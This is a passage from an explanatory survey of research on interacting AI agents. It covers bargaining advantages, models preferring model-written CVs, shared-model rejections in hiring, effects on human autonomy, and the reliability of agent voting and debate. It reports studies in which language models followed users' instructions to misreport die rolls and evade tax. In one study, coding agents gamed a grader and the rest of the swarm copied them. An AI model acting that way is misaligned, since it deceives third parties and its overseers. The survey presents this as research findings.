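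A 2% loss recurs with every purchase, so people who spend more have more to gain by paying to avoid it. Suppose a better agent costs €200 a year and saves 2% on everything it buys. It pays for itself only if its owner spends more than €10,000 a year through it. Someone who spends €50,000 gains €800 by subscribing. Someone who spends €5,000 would lose €100 by subscribing, so they keep the weaker agent and pay €100 more for their purchases than they would with the better one. The gap between the two people grows even though the subscription costs everyone the same and both have chosen well.

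Among newer models, the more capable agent does not always get the better deal. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Within one company's range, the more capable model usually took more of the gains. For example, replacing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5-mini as the buyer, against the same seller, reduced the buyer's share from 37.9% to 35.2%. This pattern did not hold between companies. Alibaba's best Qwen model, though highly capable, kept only 27% of the gains when selling to the other companies' best models. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) also found no consistent link between a model's size and its bargaining results.

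Stronger models still protected users from the worst outcomes. In Liang and Xu's study, the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. Stronger models also increased the total gain, so a better agent does not always win at the other side's expense.

Instructions may matter more than Project Deal suggests. In Liang and Xu's experiments, how the two sides divided the gains depended most on how patient the prompts told the agents to be. *Agentic Interactions* (2026) had people write instructions for buying and selling agents, and found that results varied at least as much as when people bargained in person. Some people were much better than others at getting an agent to pursue what they wanted, a skill the study calls "machine fluency". One possible explanation is that telling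 an agent to be tough mostly changes its tone, while telling it what its user loses by waiting changes which offers it accepts. If so, people who know what to tell an agent would still have an advantage if everyone used the same one.

### When models prefer text written by models

People who write for themselves may be at a disadvantage before any bargaining begins. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, gave language models two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model, and asked which item they would choose. They tested 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and showed each pair in both orders to reduce the effect of position. Models chose the item described by GPT-4 for 89% of products, compared with 36% for human judges. The models and human judges chose it for 78% and 61% of papers, and 70% and 58% of films, respectively.

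The comparison with human judges helps test whether GPT-4 simply writes better descriptions. If it did, people should have preferred them about as often as the models did. But only 13 people took part, six for each type of item, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. Models and people chose film summaries by the older GPT-3.5 about equally often.

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found a similar pattern using 2,245 CVs that people wrote before generative AI was common. Models usually preferred a version they had written themselves, even after the researchers controlled for content quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own CVs. Some models also preferred their own writing to other models'.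 DeepSeek-V3 did so strongly, while GPT-4o showed no consistent preference. Using the employer's model may therefore help an applicant more than using the best model.

Laurito and colleagues call the price of access to a good model a "gate tax" on people who would otherwise face discrimination. It is unfair to those who cannot pay, and to those who can, because they are paying to get around a fault in someone else's system. If every applicant paid, nobody would gain an advantage, as when both Ana and Ben upgrade.

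Employers can reduce this unfairness with little burden on applicants. Xu and colleagues either told the models to ignore a CV's origin and judge only its content, or combined a model's verdict with those of smaller models that were worse at recognising their own writing. These measures reduced the models' preference for CVs they had written over human-written ones by 17% to 63%.

### Rejected by the same model everywhere

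An unfair decision does limited harm if the next one is likely to be different. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants, and their mistakes are independent. All five will reject the same qualified person in about 3 cases out of 10,000 (0.2⁵, or 0.032%). If all five use one model that makes the same mistakes for each employer, they will all reject the same 20%, or 2,000 out of 10,000. If three employers use one model and two use another that errs independently, all five will reject 4%, or 400 out of 10,000.

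Each employer wrongly rejects 2,000 people in all three cases, so an auditor who examined one employer at a time would find no difference. Creel and Hellman (2021), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that arbitrary rejection becomes a moral concern when the same algorithm shuts a person out of many opportunities, though a single arbitrary rejection usually is not one. They extend this to different algorithms built on the same data. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) likewise suggests that shared components can be enough to cause the same people to be rejected repeatedly, so five products from five vendors may offer little protection if all run on one language model. These repeated rejections are correlated errors, which also weaken the decisions of agents that vote as a group.

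Real hiring data show the effect on a smaller scale. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied more than 3 million people who applied for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. One company, pymetrics, scored all of them on how they played a set of online games. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation every time. The average rejection rate was 41.8%, and if ten decisions at that rate were independent, only about one person in 6,000 would be rejected all ten times. The comparison is rough because rejection rates varied by position, but the researchers' own analysis also found more repeated rejection than chance would produce.

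Bommasani and colleagues then calculated how every applicant would have done at every position. Each would have got at least one positive recommendation, so nobody was unsuitable for all the jobs. But an applicant would have needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

The pymetrics algorithms were not language models, and the data end in 2022. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) tested language models that chose whom to interview, and found that 17.3% of applicants were rejected everywhere, with rates from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups. But employers and the strongest applicants benefited from the models' choices.

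Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object that arguments like the five-employer example assume a fixed pass mark. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whether or not employers share a model. An applicant whom the first employer ranks second can still get the next job once the top candidate has been hired. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that a shared model is generally more likely to exclude a whole social group, and note that discrimination may be easier to find in one model than in many.

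A shared model does not reduce the number of jobs, but people look for work more than once. Suppose there are jobs for 80% of applicants every year. If one unchanging model ranks everyone, the same 20% could be left out each year. If the ranking errors varied independently from year to year, each person would still have a 20% chance of missing out in any one year, but only a 0.032% chance of missing out five years in a row. The original example also applies directly where there is no fixed number of places, such as when sellers' agents decide which buyers' messages to answer.

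### Wider access or a wider gap

Pattison and colleagues hope that agents will give ordinary people the kind of help that lawyers, brokers and personal assistants now provide mainly to the wealthy. An agent could compare prices, challenge an unfair charge or deal with complicated paperwork. A customer with a complaint often faces a company's legal department alone, so even a mediocre agent could reduce the imbalance. Sharp and colleagues add that public agents could fill in forms and claim benefits for people who would otherwise miss out.

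The same technology is available to the company, which can afford better agents and more of them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that people without the money or skills to use agents may miss the gains in education and employment, and that these inequalities are likely to compound as agents keep doing valuable work. A person can also become better off while falling further behind others. If Ben's first agent saves him €50 a year on bills but loses him €30 more on every sale, he gains only if he sells no more than once a year.

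Whether this is unfair depends partly on the task. If a stronger agent is faster at finding a benefit its user was already entitled to, nobody else is worse off. In bargaining, a ticket draw or a job application, one person's stronger agent can directly reduce what another person gets. The optimistic argument is therefore strongest for paperwork and advice, and the pessimistic one for competitive tasks.

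One objection is that most societies already accept that rich people hire better lawyers. Sharp and colleagues leave open whether agents call for a stricter standard. They may, because a person who hires a cheap lawyer usually knows it, whereas the people with Haiku did not know which model they had. A lawyer can also handle only so many cases, while a firm can use its best agent against every customer at once.

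### Testing the remedies

Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", the idea that everyone is entitled to an agent good enough to be useful. This would help people who have no agent, and a sensible minimum standard would prevent many of the worst mistakes. In Liang and Xu's study, moving from the weakest group of models to the middle one nearly eliminated loss-making contracts. But everyone in Project Deal already had a working agent, and people with weaker agents still got worse prices. They showed little sign of noticing, so a government that provided a basic agent could not rely on complaints to learn that it had fallen behind. The government would have to test its agent regularly against those companies use.

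A platform could instead match agents of similar strength, as boxing does with weight classes. It would have to do this itself, because users who don't realize they are losing won't notice a mismatch. But matching may be difficult, because Liang and Xu's results suggest that an agent's strength depends on its opponent and role. Even when both sides used the same model, buyers got 40% of the gains on average with an OpenAI model and 70% with a Qwen model. Matching would also limit whom people can trade with. For example, Ana might be unable to buy Ben's bicycle because her agent is too strong for his.

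Fixed prices protect people who don't notice a bad deal, because the worst negotiator pays the same as the best. This works only if the seller must offer everyone the same price, and it doesn't help if sellers' agents all keep that price high. Fixed prices also prevent some trades that would benefit both sides. If used bicycles must sell for €340, a buyer willing to pay €400 cannot buy from a seller who wants at least €350. Strong agents would also still find bargains faster.

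When goods have negotiated prices, people with weaker agents cannot see how much worse they do, so someone else needs to measure the gap. Anthropic found it by comparing prices for the same items across four markets, which no individual trader could have done. A platform could rerun a sample of its users' negotiations with a stronger agent and tell them how the results differed. But a platform that sells the stronger agent has a reason to exaggerate the difference, so someone who does not profit from the upgrade should run the test.

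## What delegation to interacting agents does to human autonomy

Using an agent could give Ana more say over her own life or less, even if the agent gets her the best price on everything she buys. The outcome depends on which decisions she hands over and on what it means for a person to be autonomous.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to operate without its user's involvement. Human autonomy is a person's ability to govern their own life. A more autonomous agent does not always leave its user less autonomous. An agent that pays Ana's bills for a year without asking her anything is highly autonomous, but it takes away little that she cares about. An agent that only suggests the next few words of her messages has almost no autonomy, yet it might slowly change what she says to her friends.

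### Three accounts of human autonomy

On the endorsement account, people are autonomous when they act on values they endorse on reflection. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gives the example of an addict who fails this test because he takes a drug while wishing he did not want it.

The capacity account of autonomy requires the skills to make and carry out plans, and a decent range of options. Joseph Raz imagined a man who has fallen into a pit with plenty of food and can decide little more than whether to eat now or later. He might endorse each of these choices, but with so few options he is hardly running his own life.

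Philip Pettit defines political freedom as non-domination, which means not being subject to power that others can use at will. A slave whose kind master never interferes is still dominated, because the master could interfere at any time. Non-domination also captures part of what people mean by governing their own lives.

### Where the accounts disagree

Suppose Ana has a perfect delegate, an agent that always chooses as she would after careful thought. It runs her shopping, job search and correspondence for ten years. On the endorsement account, nothing is wrong with delegating the shopping. The job search is less clear, because people often discover what they value by having to choose. If Ana never weighs a well-paid job against one near her parents, there may be no fact about what she would have chosen, in which case the agent has to decide for her.

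On the capacity account, Ana loses something as her skills fade, though not every lost skill matters. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who's in Charge?* that losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them, or act on that judgment. In their example, people who can no longer navigate by the stars are not disempowered if they have satellite navigation. Ana can probably forget how to haggle without being disempowered, but she still needs to be able to tell whether a job suits her. Non-domination depends on who can alter the agent. If its supplier can rewrite it overnight, Ana depends on the supplier's goodwill, however well the agent has served her.

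Now suppose Ana can dismiss her agent whenever she likes, but shops, landlords and employers deal only with agents. On the endorsement account, she loses no autonomy if she is happy with her agent, but a neighbour who hates delegating does, because he acts against his values every day. On the capacity account, both lack a real choice, since dismissing the agent means going without a job or a flat.

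Non-domination is hard to apply to this case because there may be nobody who dominates Ana. Suppose a letting agency keeps a telephone line for people without agents. The line costs €2,000 a month and each caller brings in €10, so it breaks even at 200 callers. When one of the 200 gets an agent, the line loses money, the agency closes it, and the other 199 can no longer get through. The caller who left did nothing wrong, and a business does not dominate its customers by closing a loss-making service. Somebody clearly dominates Ana only if a few companies supply all the agents and can change their terms at will, knowing that customers cannot leave. The capacity account seems to describe her problem better.

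In the last case, several agents adapt to Ana's tastes and together reshape them. She initially spends 10 of every 100 leisure hours on cycling. Four agents from different suppliers choose her videos, news, shopping and social events, and every week each of them adds 1% to her current cycling time. After a year, one such agent would bring her to about 17 hours. Four would bring her to about 77, because each would also build on the increases caused by the others. Real tastes would not grow so smoothly, but the change would be hard to catch because a supplier that checked its own agent would find only a 1% adjustment to something Ana had just chosen.

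A year later, Ana sincerely endorses her love of cycling, because she reflects on it with the tastes she now has. Her skills are intact, and the other hobbies still exist, though she hears less about them. No supplier could have steered the result alone. So a change that Ana would have rejected at the start can satisfy all three accounts. Some philosophers therefore add the condition that a value is a person's own only if she would not reject the way she came to hold it. Under this condition, Ana's love of cycling is not her own if she would object on learning what the four agents did. The condition still allows some outside influence, since most people are content to have picked up tastes from their friends.

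### Delegation and dishonesty

What people choose depends on how they give the instruction, so the idea of a delegate that chooses "as you would" is less definite than it sounds. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people watch ten die rolls and report the results for money. Each report earned its value in cents, from one to six, and participants could cheat by reporting a higher number than they saw. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a simple program to do it. The results were nearly the same in a study of 597 people, where the method was assigned at random, and in another of 801, where those offered a machine could decline it.

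| Method | What the participant did | Honest participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No delegation | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Rules | Stated what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Training data | Picked one of three sets of example reports | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The 15% is hard to interpret because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who turned it at random would have scored about 14%. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported.

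Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's reluctance to see themselves as cheats. Someone who writes the rule "if the die shows 1, report 6" has to see themselves as a cheat, while someone who turns a dial towards profit does not. The dial may have led people to act against values they endorse, or it may have freed them to do what they already wanted. Either way, a delegate that copies Ana's choices at the dial will behave differently from one that copies what she does in person.

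In a further study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine to report die rolls. About a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, with no clear difference between those for humans and those for machines. In this task and a similar one about evading tax, human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although they earned more by obeying. Four language models carried out about 95% in the die-roll task and about 60% in the tax task. An explicit ban on misreporting, added at the end of the user's instructions, reduced the models' cheating most, while most of the models still cheated after general reminders about honesty. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse more often.

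Each principal in these experiments used one agent, and nobody was bargaining on the other side. Telling an agent to "get me the best price" in a negotiation is much like turning a dial to profit. A human go-between might have refused to invent a rival bidder for Ben's bicycle, which would have protected Ana and perhaps also Ben's view of himself as honest. Choosing an agent by its results may not help. When Köbis and colleagues let participants choose agents by their past reports, the participants preferred dishonest agents.

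### Skills and preferences after using one assistant

Some experimental evidence suggests that people do worse alone after an AI has helped them. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the largest, participants worked through 11 fraction problems, and about half of the participants had a GPT-5 assistant that already had the answers. Everyone then solved three more problems without it. Those who had used the assistant solved 71% of these, compared with 77% in the control group. In a reading test, the figures were 76% and 89%, and those who had used the assistant skipped 8% of the questions, compared with 1% in the control group.

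How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the fraction experiment, those who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the test problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. People chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the lower scores. The sessions lasted only about 15 minutes and the test came immediately afterwards, so the results are better evidence of missed practice and reduced effort than of the loss of an established skill.

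Other trials have had conflicting results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz. In another, by Contractor and Reyes, 211 people took a supervised test without an AI assistant, and those who had used one beforehand scored 0.27 standard deviations higher. Most of that gain remained a week later, but it disappeared among people who had used the assistant to write text for them rather than to explain concepts.

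The closest example of experienced professionals losing a skill comes from medicine. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before their clinics introduced it, and in 22.4% of those done without AI afterwards. The study compared two periods, so something else may have changed between them.

Preferences can also shift. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, analysed 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days, on topics assigned at random. The share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could choose both). The preference for AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among those assigned personal topics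 and hardly changed among those assigned impersonal ones. The study measured stated preferences, not whom people turned to. It is also hard to say whether anyone lost autonomy, since someone who tries a new source of support and likes it has learned something. Under the historical condition, the answer depends on whether they would mind how the change came about.

Sharma and colleagues looked for more direct signs of lost autonomy in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They used an AI classifier to flag conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgments, or lead to actions that do not fit the user's values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Some users regretted sending messages the AI had written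 for them, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

All of these studies concern one person using one assistant. They apply to agent societies only to the extent that people will also rely on agents that deal with other agents. People who do so will probably see less of the work and so get even less practice.

### Several agents at once

A few experiments have placed one person in a discussion with several agents. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), 127 people each discussed a question with three GPT-4o agents over four rounds. On factual questions, people changed their opinions fastest and most when all three agents opposed them from the start. In another version, one agent disagreed and the other two joined it one at a time. People changed their opinions less, but their confidence kept rising, as if each switch were new evidence.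 Effects were smaller on questions of value, which is mildly reassuring on the endorsement account. Some participants suspected the agents were coordinating and held to their views more firmly.

When agents try to persuade people, their number matters less than how they appear to behave. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) found that groups of agents shifted people's opinions more than a single agent did. But in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), a second agent made a persuasive one more effective only if the second agent appeared to be persuaded. When it resisted, people changed their attitudes to eating habits less than they did without it.

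*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to Ana's case, in which four agents reshape her tastes. People and agents were paired at random for 40 rounds. Both partners described the same abstract shape, then saw each other's description. When agents made up one-eighth of the group, members agreed more closely than in an all-human group and mostly used human ideas. Agreement fell by 23% when agents made up a third of the group. It recovered when they made up three-quarters, but in those groups the people had moved towards the agents. In the groups with few agents, 80% of the final expressions compared the shape to something familiar, such as a sitting rabbit. In the groups with many, 5% did, and the rest mostly listed triangles and squares.

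No agent was told to persuade anyone. The agents all ran on one model, so they started with similar descriptions, and they changed them less than the people did. At first, people resisted copying partners they took to be AI, but they gave in as more of the group used the same descriptions. When the agents ran on a smaller model, groups that were one-third agents reached about as much agreement as groups with few agents. How people describe a shape is very different from what they value, so these results show that the mechanism in the thought experiment can work, but not that it works on anything important.

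### The case that agents will free people

Pattison and colleagues argue that loyal agents could greatly increase their users' autonomy. Much of the web is built to capture attention and sell it, so an agent should be compared with a feed designed to keep people scrolling. An agent could instead filter what reaches the user according to goals the user endorses on reflection, and handle the forms and menus that take up the user's time.

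Agents could also weaken platforms' power over users. People stay with services they dislike because leaving takes effort, and an agent that works across many services can do most of that work. A platform that knows its users can leave easily is less free to change the terms on them. This would protect even users who never leave, which is the kind of protection that matters for non-domination.

Some of the benefits come from agents interacting with each other. Disputing a wrongful €3 charge is not worth an hour of Ana's time, but if 100,000 customers paid it, the company has taken €300,000. Pattison and colleagues suggest that agents could identify such shared grievances and help customers complain or leave together, which individuals rarely have time to organise.

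This is a strong argument on all three accounts, and people who struggle with paperwork or have little free time would gain most. But the argument depends on the agents being loyal, and Pattison and colleagues acknowledge that reliably aligning agents with users' interests is still a central challenge. If a supplier takes commissions from sellers, or can change the agent at will, power has only moved from the platform to the supplier. Competition may not correct this, because Sharma and colleagues found that users rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk more favourably than average. Loyal agents could also create the world of the second thought experiment. As they get better, more people will use them, and fewer callers will be left to keep the telephone line open.

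### What people still do at each level

Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose five levels that describe how much a user takes part in an agent's work. The table applies them to Ana's search for a bicycle.

| Level | Ana's role | What she still does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | Searches and bargains herself, and asks for help when she wants it |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the work, edits the plan and can take over at any time |
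| 3 | Consultant | Gives her preferences and requests changes, but cannot take over |
| 4 | Approver | Confirms the purchase or supplies a password when the agent needs one |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the log and can switch the agent off |

Designers choose the level, so even a highly capable agent can work at level 1 or 2, where its user keeps practising. At level 4, people may start to approve whatever the agent proposes. Ana sees a price of €340 and a button to approve it, but she would have to read the whole negotiation to know what she was agreeing to. At level 5, an off-switch prevents further purchases but does not undo those the agent has already made.

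Dealing with other agents pushes users towards higher levels of agent autonomy. If Ben's agent answers within a second and Ana's has to wait until she finishes work, another buyer will probably get the bicycle. A developer can choose its own agent's level but not how long other agents will wait. The levels can also mislead when agents use other agents. Feng, McDonald and Zhang count an AI as a possible user, so an agent may consult its user at every step without involving a person.

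### Conditions for keeping autonomy intact

Delegation leaves a person's autonomy intact if they understand what they have handed over, can take it back, have a real alternative to delegating, and can contest the results.

She can understand the agent without following every step, but she needs to know which decisions it makes, whose interests it serves and what it will do when her instructions don't cover a situation. The die-roll study suggests that she should also have to say plainly what she is asking for, and Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy to claim ignorance. Slow changes in her tastes are harder to notice, because she would need a record of what all her agents had suggested, and no single supplier has one.

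Revocability means that a user can dismiss the agent or change its supplier. This is worth little if the user has forgotten how to manage without an agent, so its value depends on keeping some skills in practice.

A real alternative to delegating matters because many people would use it. In the natural-language studies by Köbis and colleagues, 74% of participants who had tried the task both ways said they would rather do it themselves in future. But Ana's supplier cannot guarantee an alternative, because that depends on whether shops and landlords will still deal with her in person, which a law could require.

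When agents deal with agents, the hardest condition to meet is the ability to contest results. Ana has to understand a result before she can contest it, and she may not know that she got a bad deal. In Project Deal, people with weaker agents mostly did not know. She also needs someone who can change the result. If a company's chatbot wrongly refuses a customer a refund, the customer can complain to the company. But if a convention among sellers' agents hurt Ana, complaining to Ben would not change it, because he did not set it and has no control over it. Cancelling her purchase would leave the convention in place for the next buyer.

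## How reliable the decisions of groups of AI agents are

An organisation that doubts a single agent's judgement can ask several agents and follow the majority. If Ana contests a refused loan, for example, the bank might reply that eleven agents reviewed her application and most voted against it. Whether this should persuade her depends on how often each agent is right and whether they judged separately.

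### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for asking more judges is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. According to *Bridging Dependence* (2026), the theorem assumes that a group chooses between two answers, only one of them correct, by a majority vote in which everyone takes part. It also assumes that all voters have the same chance of being right, which is above one half, and that they are independent, so knowing whether one voter is right gives no clue about the others. Under these assumptions, among groups with an odd number of voters, larger ones are more likely to be right, and the probability approaches 100% as the group grows.

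Suppose eleven independent agents each judge 70% of loan applications correctly. The probability that exactly *j* of them are right is C(11, *j*) × 0.7ʲ × 0.3¹¹⁻ʲ, where C(11, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* agents out of eleven. Summing this for *j* from 6 to 11 gives the probability that the majority is right, which is about 92%, and with 25 agents it would be about 98%. But if each agent were right only 40% of the time, a majority of eleven would be right about 25% of the time, so voting would make the group less accurate than a single agent.

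If the eleven agents always err together, the majority is right 70% of the time, because ten of the votes only repeat the first. Suppose instead that the agents share one judgement in half the cases and judge independently in the other half. The majority is then right in 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 92%, or about 81%, of cases. Extra agents help only in the independent half, so no number of agents could raise the overall figure above 85%.

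Sharing also makes unanimous votes less reliable. Eleven independent agents that all agree are almost certainly right. In the half-shared example, however, nearly all unanimous votes come from cases where the agents share a judgement, so they are right only about 71% of the time. A split vote is right 92% of the time, because it can happen only when the agents judge separately. Unanimous votes are usually more reliable in practice than in this example, since agents also agree when a case is easy.

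Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that voters' independence and competence are in fundamental tension. Agents that all read Ana's complete file will judge better on average, but a misleading file will mislead all of them. Giving each agent a different part of the file makes their errors less alike, but each agent then knows less.

### How far models err together

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Upgrading every model on a panel may therefore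 reduce the number of errors but increase the proportion that the models have in common.

Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random picking would predict, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people fall for the same ones too. Any mistakes in the answer key would also make accurate models seem to err together when they are right.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much information a panel of models loses when their errors are correlated. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, they provide roughly as much information as *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine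 models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the equivalent number above 2.6.

The panel of nine models was right 72% of the time. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges who agreed would almost never be wrong.

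The best single model did as well as the panel on this dataset and better on two others. But the best model differed between datasets, and nobody could have known which to trust without the correct answers. By the same measure, human annotators were equivalent to 5.8 independent judges. This comparison is biased in favor of the humans, because a mistake shared by most of the 100 annotators would count as the correct answer.

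The formula is also only a rough guide to accuracy. In the half-shared example the correlation is 0.5, so by the formula the eleven agents are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones. Yet as a group they are right 81% of the time, more often than three independent agents would be (78%).

Errors can be even more correlated in practice. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) tested Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on predictions about shares and found a correlation of 0.96 between their errors. The three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters, and their majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected if their errors had been independent.

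When a panel has to come up with options as well as judge them, it matters whether the models have different ideas. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 responses per model to each request. They used software to score how similar the responses were in meaning, with 1 for identical texts. In 79% of cases, a single model's responses to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may therefore not bring real diversity.

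Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that two answers to the same request will look similar even if their ideas differ. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8 for similarity. Pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. They leave open whether models are unusually uniform, because they had no comparison with human writers. They found that 80.5% of responses from 15 newer models compared time to a river, but that suitable prompts made responses more varied.

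### Herding among coding agents

Even agents that start with different ideas can lose them by watching each other. Bakker (2026), in *Full Visibility Makes Agent Swarms Converge Prematurely*, had 32 coding agents work on one hard optimisation problem and varied only whose attempts and scores each agent could see. Each agent saw either all the others (full visibility) or only three or six of them (sparse networks).

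The fully visible agents copied the best program they could find. More than half of them ended up working on descendants of a single program, and they reached that point about twice as fast as agents in a sparse network. That program had scored only slightly higher than the others, so an early accident may have decided which one the agents copied. In a hypothetical case where one program scores 101 and another 100, every agent would drop the second, even if a week's work could have raised its score to 150.

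Bakker also scored the programs on a held-out test that the agents could not see. In a fully visible swarm, once one agent learned to game the grader it could see, nearly all the others copied it, much as Vaid's programmers copied cheats. Over 90% of the swarm's late gains then disappeared on the held-out test. After the fully visible swarms stalled, the sparse networks kept improving and gained 5 to 16 times as much on that test. The multiple is large partly because the stalled swarms gained very little.

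Each agent wrote about a million tokens (roughly, pieces of words), so Bakker did only three or four runs per condition. Gaming spread in all four fully visible runs and in one of the 13 sparse ones. If visibility made no difference, a split that extreme would occur about once in 480 tries, so chance is an unlikely explanation. It is less certain that the result holds for other kinds of work, though a smaller set of runs with another model and another problem showed the same pattern.

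Communication can also help a great deal. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) let agents share findings in a common folder while they worked on ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar problems. A team solved as many tasks as a group four times its size whose agents worked separately. On a task to write the smallest possible program for recognising handwritten digits, a team of four agents beat the best known human solution. But separate agents sometimes did better when computing power was limited or there was no clear measure of progress.

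The two findings are compatible, because sharing spreads whatever scores well. This helps if the score measures what people want, but does harm if agents can game the score or if it favours an early leader. A panel that decides on loans or diagnoses usually has no score to check its answers against, so it may not get the benefits that Park and colleagues found.

### Whether debate corrects errors

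In a typical debate between AI agents, each agent answers separately, reads the others' answers and reasons, and revises its answer over a few rounds before a final vote. An agent may notice its mistake when it reads a better argument, but it may also give up a correct answer because the others disagree.

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared debates between three copies of a model with the same number of rounds in which each copy reconsidered its answer alone. Debate improved accuracy over a simple vote on the first answers by 1.2 percentage points for two models and by 0.5 points for a third, though the third result was statistically inconclusive. But unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common after debate than after reconsidering alone. After twelve rounds, three debating copies were equivalent to between 1.02 and 1.07 independent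 voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for three copies reconsidering alone.

Batra and colleagues also interrupted agents that were about to change their answers, after they had read the other agents' messages but before they wrote any reasoning. Between 49% and 65% of these agents, depending on the model, already gave their final answer. Much of the reasoning in a debate transcript may therefore justify a decision the agent had already made, which would make the transcript a poor record of why the panel agreed.

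Disagreement also disappears quickly in larger and more varied panels. In Shu's *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), seven models from seven providers judged whether computer programs were correct. One round of debate raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Of the verdicts that changed, 96.3% moved towards the majority. Before the debate, two-thirds of the panel's wrong decisions had at least one dissenting model. By the third round, every wrong decision was unanimous.

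When Shu asked the judges to look again without showing them anyone else's verdict, unanimity still rose about 80% as much as it did with debate, so debate was not the only cause. In Batra and colleagues' study, by contrast, agents that reconsidered alone mostly stayed divided on contested questions. Shu's figures also cover only the 291 of 600 programs for which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round, and these were easier than average.

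Whether debate helps seems to depend on how many agents are wrong at the start. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gave false information to some members of three-agent teams. With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than a vote, and it was worse on ethical questions because the misinformed agent persuaded others who would have outvoted it. With two or three misinformed agents, debate usually did better than a vote. Someone choosing between the two methods rarely knows how many agents are misinformed.

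Theorists also disagree about whether debate helps. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares two accounts. One is a proof that debate can beat a majority vote if at least one agent starts with an answer close to the truth and certain other conditions hold. In the other, debate leaves each agent's chance of being right unchanged on average. Results in *Debate or Vote* (2025) vary by subject. Over five rounds of debate, one small model's average accuracy fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic and rose from 82% to 83% on common-sense questions.

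Most of these experiments used small models, and stronger ones may be better at telling a good argument from a popular one. So far, though, there is little reason to hold a debate when a vote would be enough. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, found that ten debating copies of a model used 2.1 to 3.4 times as much text as copies that corrected their own work, and were no more accurate.

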